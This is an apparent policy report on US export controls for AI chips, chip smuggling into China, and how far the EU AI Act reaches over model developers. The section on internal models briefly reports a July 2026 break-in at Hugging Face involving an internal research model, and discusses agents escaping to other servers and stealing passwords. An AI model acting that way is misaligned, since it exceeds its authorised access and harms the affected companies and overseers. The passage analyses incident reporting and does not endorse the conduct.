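Nvidia's H200, for example, is a 2024 chip that is still powerful enough to train large models. Nvidia designs it in Santa Clara, California. TSMC prints its circuits in Taiwan and packages it with high-bandwidth memory, most of which comes from South Korea. Another company builds the finished chips into servers and ships them to a customer such as a cloud company near Kuala Lumpur.

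The United States claims authority over that shipment through the foreign direct product rule. The rule can cover a product made abroad if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if it is made in a factory whose essential equipment is. The H200 meets both tests because its design is American technology and TSMC's factories depend on machines from the American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. A chip designed in Shenzhen can meet the second test if TSMC makes it, and the United States used this test to cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020.

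American export law does not require a licence for every product it covers. Whether a chip needs one depends on how powerful it is, where it is going and who will receive it.

BIS, the bureau that administers the regulations, measures a chip's computing power by "total processing performance", or TPP. TPP is the number of trillions of operations a chip can do each second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The H200 does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. The strictest controls start at a TPP of 4,800, or lower for chips with high performance relative to their area.

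Sellers need a licence to send such chips to China and several dozen other countries. On 19 November 2026 BIS added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of chips being illegally re-exported. The shipment to Kuala Lumpur now needs a licence, unless the buyer or its parent company has its headquarters in the United States.

A company headquartered in China needs a licence for these chips wherever it wants to install them, so Alibaba needs one for a data centre in Japan as well as for one in Hangzhou (Holland & Knight, 2026). Companies had asked whether this 2023 requirement was still in force. In guidance on 31 May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed that it was, but said that legitimate data centre operators could keep using the chips they had "until further notice".

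TSMC also has to check its customers. In 2024 researchers found a processor made by TSMC inside a Huawei AI chip, four years after TSMC stopped supplying Huawei. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (January 2025) requires chip factories and packaging companies to presume that an advanced processor is a restricted data-centre chip, unless the designer is on an approved list or they can show otherwise. The November 2026 rule left designers from some countries with fewer ways to overcome the presumption.

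The foreign direct product rule fits poorly with the usual grounds for jurisdiction in international law. A shipment can go from Taiwan to Malaysia, and both the server maker and the cloud company may be foreign. The United States bases its claim to jurisdiction on where the technology came from. Companies obey mainly because the United States could cut them off from American machines, software and spare parts, and TSMC could not run its factories for long without those. TSMC also has factories in Arizona and earns most of its revenue from American customers. A reseller in Shenzhen has much less to lose by breaking the rule.

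### The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan

Four other governments could cut off the supply of the H200 to all buyers. Taiwan and South Korea could withhold its processor and memory, respectively, and the Netherlands and Japan could withhold machines and materials that the chip factories need. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. Japanese companies supply most of the machines that coat and develop silicon wafers, and much of the light-sensitive chemical those machines use.

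The vetoes would take effect at different speeds. If Taiwan banned exports of AI chips, buyers would notice within weeks. If the Dutch government banned exports of new ASML machines, existing ones would keep working for years if ASML's engineers continued to service them. South Korea's veto is weaker because Micron, an American company, makes the same kind of memory.

The Netherlands and Japan have restricted exports of chipmaking equipment to China, largely at the request of the US government. The Dutch government has never let ASML sell its extreme ultraviolet machines there, and in 2023 it also began to require export licences for the more advanced machines of the previous generation. Japan began to require licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment in the same year.

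The Netherlands and Japan refused one American request, however. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, written in early 2025, recounts how the Biden administration asked them to stop their companies from servicing chipmaking machines already in Chinese factories. Both governments restricted spare parts and upgrades but not servicing. Their companies argued that Chinese engineers who had trained on the machines would quickly take over the work, and that foreign suppliers would no longer know what the factories were doing.

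The United States had already made American toolmakers withdraw their engineers from China's advanced factories. Because of the refusal, foreign toolmakers had to withdraw only employees with American passports, and the rest could keep working there. Rhodium Group cites a Financial Times report that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, had raised the share of usable chips on its line for Huawei's AI processors from 20% to 40% in a year.

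South Korea has mostly let Washington decide whether its firms can sell advanced memory chips to China. In December 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China and extended the foreign direct product rule to more chipmaking equipment. Rhodium Group writes that countries with matching controls, such as Germany, received exemptions, while the restrictions applied to South Korea and Singapore. Huawei's AI chips depended entirely on Korean memory, but the press had reported the planned restrictions six months earlier, which gave Huawei time to stockpile it.

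In June 2025, Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its own list of foreign companies that Taiwanese firms may supply only with a government licence. American law already blocked many of those sales, but the listing gave Taiwanese officials the power to refuse them too.

None of the four governments appears to have used its position in the chip supply chain to demand anything about how developers train or test AI models. Doing so would be difficult. A Dutch condition on OpenAI's safety testing, for example, would have to pass through ASML's sale to TSMC, TSMC's contract with Nvidia, and Nvidia's contract with Microsoft before it reached OpenAI. The four governments could threaten to cut off supplies altogether, but that would hurt their own companies' best customers and invite retaliation. Rhodium Group points out that, under its December 2024 rules, the United States claims authority over some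 foreign machines that contain even one American chip.

### The 2022 rules, the diffusion rule and its withdrawal

The United States has changed its chip controls almost every year since 2022.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for exporting powerful AI chips and advanced chipmaking equipment to China, which in effect banned the H100 |
| October 2023 | A new performance test that caught the H800, a slower-connecting version of the H100 made for China; licences for Chinese companies' sites abroad |
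| December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory |
| January 2025 | The diffusion rule, a worldwide licensing system |
| April 2025 | Licences for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to satisfy the earlier rules |
| May 2025 | Announcement that the government would not enforce the diffusion rule |
| July 2025 | End of the H20 restriction |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for selling the H200 to China |
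| November 2026 | Controls on renting chips to Chinese companies; licences for five more countries; formal repeal of the diffusion rule |

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) and its 2022 predecessor let Nvidia design chips just below the limits. In 2024 about a million Nvidia chips reached China legally, mostly H800s and H20s, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips that year.

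The diffusion rule was the most ambitious of these measures, and it would have applied to the whole world. The Biden administration published it in its last days as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. According to Rhodium Group, the rule divided countries into three groups. Eighteen close partners could buy chips freely, China and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy almost none, and all other countries faced caps, which a data centre operator could ease by meeting American security standards.

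The rule also limited where American companies could put their own chips. Hyperscalers that wanted the easier terms had to keep at least half of their AI compute in the United States. Rhodium Group interpreted the rule as an attempt to keep frontier model training in the United States and trusted countries, and to make other countries rely on American suppliers before China could make enough chips to compete.

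The rule angered some of the countries and companies it was supposed to tie to the United States. It put EU members in different groups even though they share a single market. The American chipmakers' trade association, SIA (2025), called the rule "poorly calibrated" and complained that its quotas covered many mainstream products, whatever the buyer wanted them for. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule. It has since negotiated with governments one at a time, as it did with the Emirates, so a country's access to chips now depends more on its relations with Washington than on a published quota.

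### Sales to China in December 2026

American law now allows some sales of AI chips to China that it used to forbid. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials consider applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 qualifies, but Nvidia's newer B200 does not. The exporter must accept several conditions:

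- The sale must not delay any American customer's order.
- Total shipments of the product to China may not exceed half of what American customers have received.
- An independent American laboratory must test samples in the United States before export, so chips made in Taiwan have to go to China by way of the United States.
- The Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely, and the exporter must give officials a list of remote users connected with China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.

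Officials still apply a presumption of refusal to more powerful chips, chips sent to China from any country other than the United States, and chips for Chinese companies' data centres outside China.

The Chinese government then also limited the sales. In July 2026 the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that exports of the H200 to China had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). In August ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries under Chinese import licences. The United States allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but Beijing required most of them to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. This requirement is hard to reconcile with the American rule, which is more lenient towards chips going into China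 than towards chips for Chinese companies' sites in other countries.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the third quarter. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts that Nvidia had stopped shipping them and had left them out of its forecast (Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026)). In early December, Nvidia could still apply for licences to sell the H200 to China but was not selling any there.

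### Smuggled chips

Chinese companies also get chips illegally. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with 90% confidence. The median estimate is 660,000, which would be about a third of China's AI compute.

Epoch AI combined two estimates of the number of smuggled chips. For one, it added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing from legitimate sales. These came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, about half of them from a single case in which US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers. Epoch AI then adjusted the total for false or exaggerated allegations and for undiscovered smuggling. It assumed, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, that investigators had found between 10% and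 80% of all smuggling, most likely about a quarter. This gave a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents.

For the other estimate, Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers that reporters had found inside China by the likely sales of each dealer, then added an amount for buyers who arrange their own supply. The median was 700,000. The range was wider because a few very large dealers could change the total a lot.

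Two earlier studies produced overlapping ranges, but the overlap provides less support than it would if the estimates were independent. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that smugglers moved 140,000 chips in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk extended that figure into 2025, and Epoch AI used parts of the CNAS method to estimate dealers' sales. An error in CNAS's assumptions about dealers could therefore affect all three estimates.

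Some individual cases are also unproven. Epoch AI's total includes about 111,000 H100-equivalents for Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that had fewer chips in its data centres than it had imported. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026). The Justice Department is also investigating. But Huang conceded that he believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026).

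Trade statistics provide evidence of smuggling that does not depend on court cases or dealers. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Part of the gap could have a legal explanation, because customs offices often record imports by country of origin and exports by next destination. A server made in Malaysia and sold through Singapore could appear in China's figures as an import from Malaysia and in Malaysia's figures as an export to Singapore.

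Some buyers are public institutions. C4ADS (2026), a group that investigates illicit networks, found in Chinese government records that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. The number is small, but the buyers evidently felt little need to hide the purchases. Selling restricted chips is not illegal within China, as Epoch AI notes, so Chinese police have no reason to help enforce the controls.

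American officials can arrest a Supermicro executive in California, but they need Malaysia's cooperation to inspect a warehouse there. Even with that cooperation, inspections can fail. Allen's *Written Testimony* to a House committee describes smugglers who learned that an inspection was coming and labeled other servers with the serial numbers of servers already in China.

### Renting chips abroad

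Until November 2026, a Chinese developer could often use advanced chips legally by renting them in another country. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had issued opinions that remote use of cloud services is not an export, and that these also applied to rented computing power. A developer in Beijing that could not import a thousand B200s could rent them from a cloud company in Malaysia.

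The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which the Bureau of Industry and Security issued. The rule now covers much of the business of selling remote access to advanced chips. It controls the chips, so it largely avoids the old question of whether remote access is an export. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips are for a data centre that will supply a significant amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country.

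"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 760 H100s, far fewer than a frontier training run needs. Even at their theoretical peak speed, they would take more than four years to do the 10^26 calculations at which California's SB 53 starts to apply. A cloud company cannot avoid the threshold by dividing a customer's work among connected data centres, because the rule counts them together.

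The rule also applies when a data centre changes its customers. For example, a Malaysian company that imported chips for local banks would now need a licence to rent them to a Chinese developer. Data centres that already had large Chinese customers have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get licences to keep supplying them. Otherwise they could lose access to future chips.

The rule has several gaps:

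- It depends on what the exporter or data centre operator knows. They have to investigate who owns their customers, but a Chinese developer could still hide behind a company in another country.
- It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos for a social media app. A company could rent chips for that purpose and use them to train a chatbot, and only detailed records from the operator would show the difference.
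- It is about chips in data centres abroad, so it does not obviously stop a Chinese company from renting chips in Virginia, since nobody exports those.

Host governments will affect how well the rule works. The Commerce Department says it may punish countries that tolerate evasion, for example with import restrictions or stricter chip licensing. Malaysia therefore has a reason to check its data centres for Chinese customers, although Malaysian law may not require this and those customers bring in revenue.

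### What a chip licence controls

Export controls on chips limit who can build large AI systems and how large those systems can be. They do not normally regulate how a developer tests a model, whether it reports accidents or what it lets customers do. An American developer that buys chips for a site in Tennessee needs no export licence, and a French developer can train any model on chips it has lawfully bought.

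Licence conditions could change this. BIS already uses them to require buyers to screen remote users and secure their buildings, and the January 2026 rule requires a laboratory to examine the chip. Officials could also require foreign data centres to report large training runs, or allow chips only for developers that let outside experts test their models. The published rules on sales to China contain no such conditions. The diffusion rule would have come closer to regulating models directly by controlling exports of some closed models' weights, but BIS repealed that control and most of the rest of the rule in November.

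Such conditions would also be difficult to enforce, because once the buyer has the chips, the United States can do little more than threaten to refuse the next shipment. That threat works well on a cloud company that regularly replaces its chips, but it would have little effect on a developer that already had enough chips to train a dangerous model.

### Whether the controls slow China down

Most of the evidence that the controls slow China down concerns how few chips it can make. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that this figure could fall to around 1% by 2028 without foreign memory. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* gives similar figures of 5% for 2025, 4% for 2026 and 2% for 2027. It assumes that Huawei makes 800,000 chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate, and four million in 2027. Even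 under that assumption, Huawei falls behind because Nvidia's chips improve quickly while SMIC, which has no extreme ultraviolet machines, is stuck with an older production process.

These percentages exaggerate the shortage within China because they compare Huawei's output with Nvidia's worldwide sales, most of which go to American buyers. If Chinese companies can buy few Nvidia chips, Huawei could supply a large part of their market with output equal to 4% of Nvidia's.

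Chinese buyers' behaviour is better evidence that they are short of chips. According to Epoch AI, smuggled chips can cost 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, which few buyers would pay if they could get enough chips legally. In July 2026 Beijing prepared to allow some H200 purchases, and analysts quoted in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) said it wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck". DeepSeek has also said that limited access to chips holds it back, according to Rhodium Group.

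But Chinese developers still make strong models. In January 2025, four months after OpenAI introduced its o1 reasoning model, DeepSeek released one with similar performance and charged about 4% as much for access. Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 almost four years after the first controls. Rhodium Group argues that having more chips is still an advantage when efficient methods are available, because American developers can copy those methods and run them on larger clusters. The controls probably do more to limit how many experiments Chinese developers can run and how many customers they can serve than to prevent them from training large models.

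Critics of the controls argue that they push Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. A company that cannot be sure of its next Nvidia order has a reason to adapt its software to Huawei's chips, even if they are worse. The Chinese government has encouraged the switch. After the United States stopped restricting the H20 in July 2025, Beijing restricted its import. In 2026 Beijing let in only limited numbers of H200s, and James thinks they arrived too late because domestic suppliers had already taken much of the market. The United States gains little leverage over China by threatening to withhold chips that Beijing does not want its companies to buy.

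China wanted to make its own chips long before 2022, however, so the controls can at most have sped up that effort. Feng's analysts expect self-sufficiency to remain the goal even while China imports some H200s. If they are right, looser controls would help Chinese developers now and leave the United States with little lasting influence over them.

The disagreement depends largely on how long Chinese factories will need foreign machines and memory. If they need them for many years, the controls on equipment and memory will limit China's supply of AI chips even if nobody there buys from Nvidia. Decisions by the Dutch, Japanese and South Korean governments would then matter at least as much as Nvidia's export licences. The evidence up to December 2026 suggests that the controls have kept China's AI compute well below what it would otherwise have been. They have done much less to influence how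 Chinese developers use that compute. A developer that trained its models entirely on Huawei's chips would have no American licence conditions to obey.

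## How far the EU's AI Act reaches

The European Union has little leverage over frontier developers as their home, host or supplier, but its AI Act of 2024 sets conditions for selling AI to its roughly 450 million residents.

The Act treats AI models separately from AI systems, the products that companies build on them, such as a chatbot with its website and filters. Much of the Act sets rules for systems with sensitive uses such as hiring, and the EU postponed many of those rules in July 2026. The rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and be built into many products, stayed on schedule.

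### Who the Act covers

Under Article 2, the Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A company places a model on the market when it first supplies the model for distribution or use in the EU as part of a commercial activity. The European Commission says customers need not pay, so a free chatbot counts. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* lists examples from the Commission's guidelines, including offering a model through an API, app store, cloud service or website, and uploading it to a public library for download.

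If OpenAI releases a model in San Francisco and lets a company in Lyon use it through the API, OpenAI has placed the model on the EU market, even if the chips running the model are in Virginia. The EU can claim jurisdiction based on territory because OpenAI is supplying a customer in France.

A developer can stay outside the Act by giving up its European customers. Weil's *Are you a GPAI model provider* recommends that American developers who want to do this exclude EU use in their contracts.

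The Act reaches further for AI systems than for AI models. It covers foreign companies whose systems produce output that people use in the EU, even if nobody sells the system there. The clause for models does not mention output, so a developer that kept its model off the EU market would not fall under the model rules just because someone in the EU read the model's output.

### What developers must do

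Article 53 gives every developer of a general-purpose model four main duties:

- It must keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and give it to regulators on request.
- It must give companies that build products on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do.
- It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law.
- It must publish a summary of the content it used for training.

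Article 54 requires a developer based outside the EU to appoint a representative in the EU before placing a model on the market there. The representative checks that the documentation exists, keeps a copy for ten years and answers the regulator's questions. If the representative has reason to think the developer is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the regulator why.

The representative gives officials a contact in Europe, but not necessarily assets they could seize. It can be a specialist firm that represents several developers, and the fines in Article 101 apply to the developer.

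Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model has this risk if training it took more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can apply the duties to models below the Act's threshold.

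Developers of these models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce the risks the models pose to the EU. They must report serious incidents without undue delay. They must also protect the models and their physical infrastructure against attack, so EU law can govern the security of a data centre in Texas even though EU officials have no right to enter it.

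SB 53 mostly holds developers to the safety plans they write for themselves. The AI Act lets developers follow a code of practice or show that they comply in some other way, but the Commission decides whether that way is good enough.

These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models into compliance if they placed them on the EU market before the duties began. Frontier developers replace their models so often that this extra time mostly applies to models that are no longer at the frontier.

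### What the Commission can demand

Only the European Commission enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, through its AI Office, so a developer cannot get a more lenient regulator for these models by opening an office in Dublin instead of Paris. EU data protection law, by contrast, leaves enforcement to national regulators, and a company mostly answers to the one in the country where it has its main European office. In *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, Christoph (2026) thinks that dividing the work among 27 countries has slowed data protection cases.

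The Commission's powers took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Article 91 lets the Commission request a developer's documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. If that information is not enough, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it test the model or appoint independent experts to do so.

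Article 93 lets the Commission request that a developer meet its duties, reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has found, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model (European Commission, *Article 93*). Although these are requests, the Commission can fine a developer that ignores one. If a developer offers to reduce a risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. EU competition officials settle many cases in a similar way.

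The Act mentions APIs and source code but does not specify how much access evaluators get. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, lets the Commission ask for the model's weights, access to the machines that host it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using it. The Commission can also ask for as much access as the developer's own employees have, and can make the developer turn off any logging that would show what the evaluators were doing.

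Most companies would be reluctant to hand over their weights, since a stolen copy of a frontier model could be worth billions of dollars. The Commission has to show that the access suits the purpose of the evaluation, and its outside experts must follow security rules. A developer could still reasonably worry that sharing the weights would give spies another place to steal them from.

American export law could also block this access. If the Commission had had its powers in June and had asked to test Fable 5 while Commerce Secretary Lutnick's order was in force, Anthropic would have needed Washington's permission to agree. Article 101 allows fines only for intentional or negligent failures, so Anthropic could have argued that it had no choice, and the Commission would still have been unable to test the model.

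The July regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the EU market, before it opens a formal case. To do so, it must see an urgent risk of serious damage, for instance to health, and have preliminary evidence that a developer has broken the Act. Such an order would resemble Lutnick's in speed, but it would require evidence of a breach, and the developer could still sell the model outside the EU.

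Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply. The developer can challenge the fine in the Court of Justice of the European Union, which can cancel, reduce or increase it.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office asked developers of models with systemic risk additional questions about their duties under Article 55. Mätzler, whose firm acts as an EU representative for developers, infers that the AI Office expects developers to have prepared their documents, appointed a representative, and either signed the code of practice or found another way to comply.

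Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed the requests in an interview about a week later. The Commission did not name the companies. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), she said it had left some developers out because it had already been in close contact with them. Leaving a developer out could therefore be a sign of trust, and receiving a request does not mean that a company is under suspicion.

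Unless' *Model access is a supply chain* (2026) describes two groups of requests from the AI Office. In one, the office asked model developers how they prevent theft of their models, what access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. In the other, it asked more than 30 companies about copyright because they had not published a summary of their training data.

The copyright requests suggest that many companies had done little to comply with the Act, since the duty to publish a summary had already applied for a year. Some may not have to publish one yet, because models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027. The questions about theft and outside testing are more relevant to frontier developers, and European officials could learn things from the answers that developers do not publish.

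The AI Office called each letter a "simple request for information". In EU competition cases, the Commission cannot fine a company just for leaving a simple request unanswered. The AI Act has no such limit, and its Article 101 allows fines for failing to comply with a request under Article 91 and for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

Neither the Commission nor the companies appear to have published any replies by early December, and the Commission does not appear to have announced a formal case or fine. Representatives of national governments have discussed the matter on the European AI Board, which met on 17 September with enforcement priorities and recent AI incidents on its agenda, according to *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof* (Brinsa, 2026).

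The AI Office has also set up a tool for whistleblowers, and the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) lets companies that build products on a model report its developer. A software company in Warsaw that could not get basic documentation from an American developer could use this channel instead of suing in California.

Slow progress would fit the European Commission's plans. The Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls technical discussions with developers "a first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases where discussion is not enough. Slow progress would also fit the Commission's record with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law for large online platforms. Christoph recalls that the Commission opened a case against the social network X within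 months of that law's duties taking effect. The Commission issued its first fine under the law, €120 million against X, in December 2025, more than two years after the duties began.

Staffing is another reason to expect few cases. Christoph describes the unit that oversees models with systemic risk as small, and says even fewer outside experts are qualified to test frontier models. A report by the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Digital Omnibus, the law that amended the AI Act in July, was also due to give the office sole charge of many AI systems whose developer also built the underlying model, such as chatbots.

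Testing a frontier model is much harder for a small office than sending 30 letters, because evaluators need security clearance, suitable computers and recent experience with similar models, and developers pay people with that experience very well. The Act requires the Commission to report by August 2028 on whether the AI Office has enough powers and resources.

### When a developer would rather leave

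Article 101 caps fines at 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million cap applies only to companies with turnover below €500 million. Under the Act's text, the 3% cap also covers refusing information or access, although Christoph gives a cap of 1% for this.

A developer with revenue of $50 billion in the preceding year could be fined at most $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times the maximum for one violation of SB 53. If the EU provided 15% of that revenue, a little less than the EU's share of the world economy, the developer would take in $7.5 billion a year there, and the fine would equal about ten weeks of its EU sales. The 15% is an assumption, and the real share could easily be 10% or 20%.

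A single fine would be a poor reason for a developer to leave the EU market, because the fine is for something it has already done and leaving would not cancel it. The decision depends on the following years, when the developer can comply, stay without complying and risk more fines, or leave. It would prefer to leave only if its yearly profit from the EU were smaller than both the yearly cost of complying and the yearly fines it expected for not complying.

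Profit is the right measure of what a developer would lose by leaving the EU, because the developer would also stop paying for the chips that served European customers or use them elsewhere. The table shows the annual loss for a developer with $50 billion of revenue, depending on the EU's share of that revenue and the fraction of EU revenue it could not replace.

| EU share of revenue | EU revenue | Yearly loss at 10 cents per dollar | At 30 cents | At 50 cents |
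|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $5 billion | $0.5 billion | $1.5 billion | $2.5 billion |
| 15% | $7.5 billion | $0.75 billion | $2.25 billion | $3.75 billion |
| 20% | $10 billion | $1 billion | $3 billion | $5 billion |

If the developer lost 10 cents for each dollar of EU revenue it gave up, it would rather leave the EU than pay the maximum fine of $1.5 billion every year. At 50 cents, it would rather pay the fine. If the EU provides 15% of its revenue, the two choices cost the same at 20 cents.

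The Commission is very unlikely to impose the maximum every year, since fines must be proportionate. Complying is also much cheaper in most cases. If a developer hired 500 people to work on compliance at $500,000 each, it would spend $250 million a year, half of the smallest loss in the table. No developer of this size should leave Europe over documentation and testing.

A developer might leave the EU market over a more expensive demand, such as an order to retrain a model. Developers normally train one model for the whole world, so retraining it could disrupt sales everywhere. A developer might also withdraw a model rather than give its weights to evaluators whose security it did not trust.

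The Commission's strongest threat is to remove a model from the EU market, but that costs the developer no more than leaving would. So in the long run, the EU cannot make a developer accept costs greater than its European profits. It can still collect fines for past conduct if the developer has assets in the EU.

Because the maximum fine depends on the previous year's turnover, a long investigation can raise it for a company that is growing quickly. Suppose a developer earned $15 billion in 2025 and $50 billion in 2026. If the Commission counts from the date of its decision, as it does in competition cases, the maximum fine would be $450 million in December 2026 and $1.5 billion a month later. This gives a growing developer a reason to settle early.

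The turnover used to calculate fines includes everything a company sells, not just its AI products. Christoph estimates that 3% of the turnover of Google's parent company, Alphabet, would be more than €9 billion, although most of its revenue comes from advertising. Such a fine could exceed everything Google earns from its Gemini models in Europe, so Google has more reason than OpenAI to withdraw a model that might break the rules. But Google is also easier to fine, because its search and advertising business would remain in Europe after it withdrew the model.

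### Models used only inside a company

According to OpenAI's report, "an internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face (Andrš 2026, *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*). It is unclear whether the Act covers such a model, because the Act's rules for general-purpose models depend on a developer placing the model on the market.

The argument that the Act does not cover a model used only inside the company that developed it starts with the Act's text. The definition of a general-purpose model, quoted in *Recital 97*, leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. Article 2 separately excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and models that exist solely for scientific research. It would be odd for lawmakers to write these exclusions and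 still intend the Act to govern a research model that nobody outside the company could buy. Weil answers "Generally, no" to the question of whether the Act applies to models used only internally.

The argument that the Act can cover a model used only inside a company relies mostly on exceptions. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company places a model on the market even by using it internally, if that use is essential for providing a product or service to others or affects the rights of people in the EU. A bank that used its own model to decide on loans to people in the EU would be an easy case. A developer whose internal model writes much of the code for its commercial chatbot is a harder one, because the company could still build and sell the chatbot without that model, though development would be slower.

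The Act also has rules that apply before release. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the systemic-risk threshold, which could easily happen during training. Article 55 covers risks from a model's development as well as its sale and use. Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025) reports that the Commission treats a model's life as beginning with its large pre-training run, and that the duties continue from then on. These rules are less helpful for a model that stays in the laboratory than for one that is on its way to customers, because the Act defines a "provider" as someone who places a model on the market.

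The exclusion for research does not cover testing in real-world conditions. This exception appears to concern tests that a company chooses to run outside the laboratory, rather than an agent's accidental escape to another company's servers, though one could argue that such an agent is operating in the real world whatever its developer intended.

Lawyers and researchers have not settled whether the Act covers AI models that a company keeps in-house. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), written for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, identifies four readings of Article 2 that would bring internal models or systems under the Act, and tests them against the research exclusions. Andrš warns companies not to assume that keeping a model in-house keeps it outside the law. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission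 can evaluate models before release, which would be true only if the Act already covered them at that stage.

The argument that the Act does not cover an internal model is stronger if the developer uses the model only for research and never plans to sell it. The Commission's guidelines can explain the Act but cannot extend it, and the Court of Justice would have the final say. The Commission has a reasonable case for covering a model that does essential work on a commercial product. Many internal models may fall between these two cases, because developers increasingly use their strongest unreleased models to build the next ones.

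The July incident did not fully test how far the Act reaches. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the Act required OpenAI to report the incident, and notes that OpenAI did disclose it to the AI Office. OpenAI's wording suggests that more than one model was involved, and if any of them was already on sale in Europe, its developer had reporting duties for that model. The paper warns that the Act may not require reports of future incidents. An obvious example would be an escape involving only an unreleased model.

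The Act's definition of a serious incident could also leave out some break-ins. It covers deaths and serious injuries, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. An agent that stole a password and read some source code might not have caused any of these.

For unreleased models, the Commission's uncertain legal authority is a greater obstacle than a lack of leverage. OpenAI sells other models to many Europeans, so the Commission could put pressure on the company over an unreleased one. But OpenAI could reply that the Commission had no right to ask. The Commission also might not know that the model existed, though a whistleblower could tell it. California's officials should find out sooner, through the regular risk summaries that SB 53 requires.

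## Developers with no local presence and models anyone can download

A foreign firm with no office, staff or bank account in Europe, and few paying customers there, can ignore the fines and bans in the EU's AI Act. European data protection regulators ran into the same problem with Clearview AI, an American company that sells facial recognition.

### Clearview AI's unpaid fines

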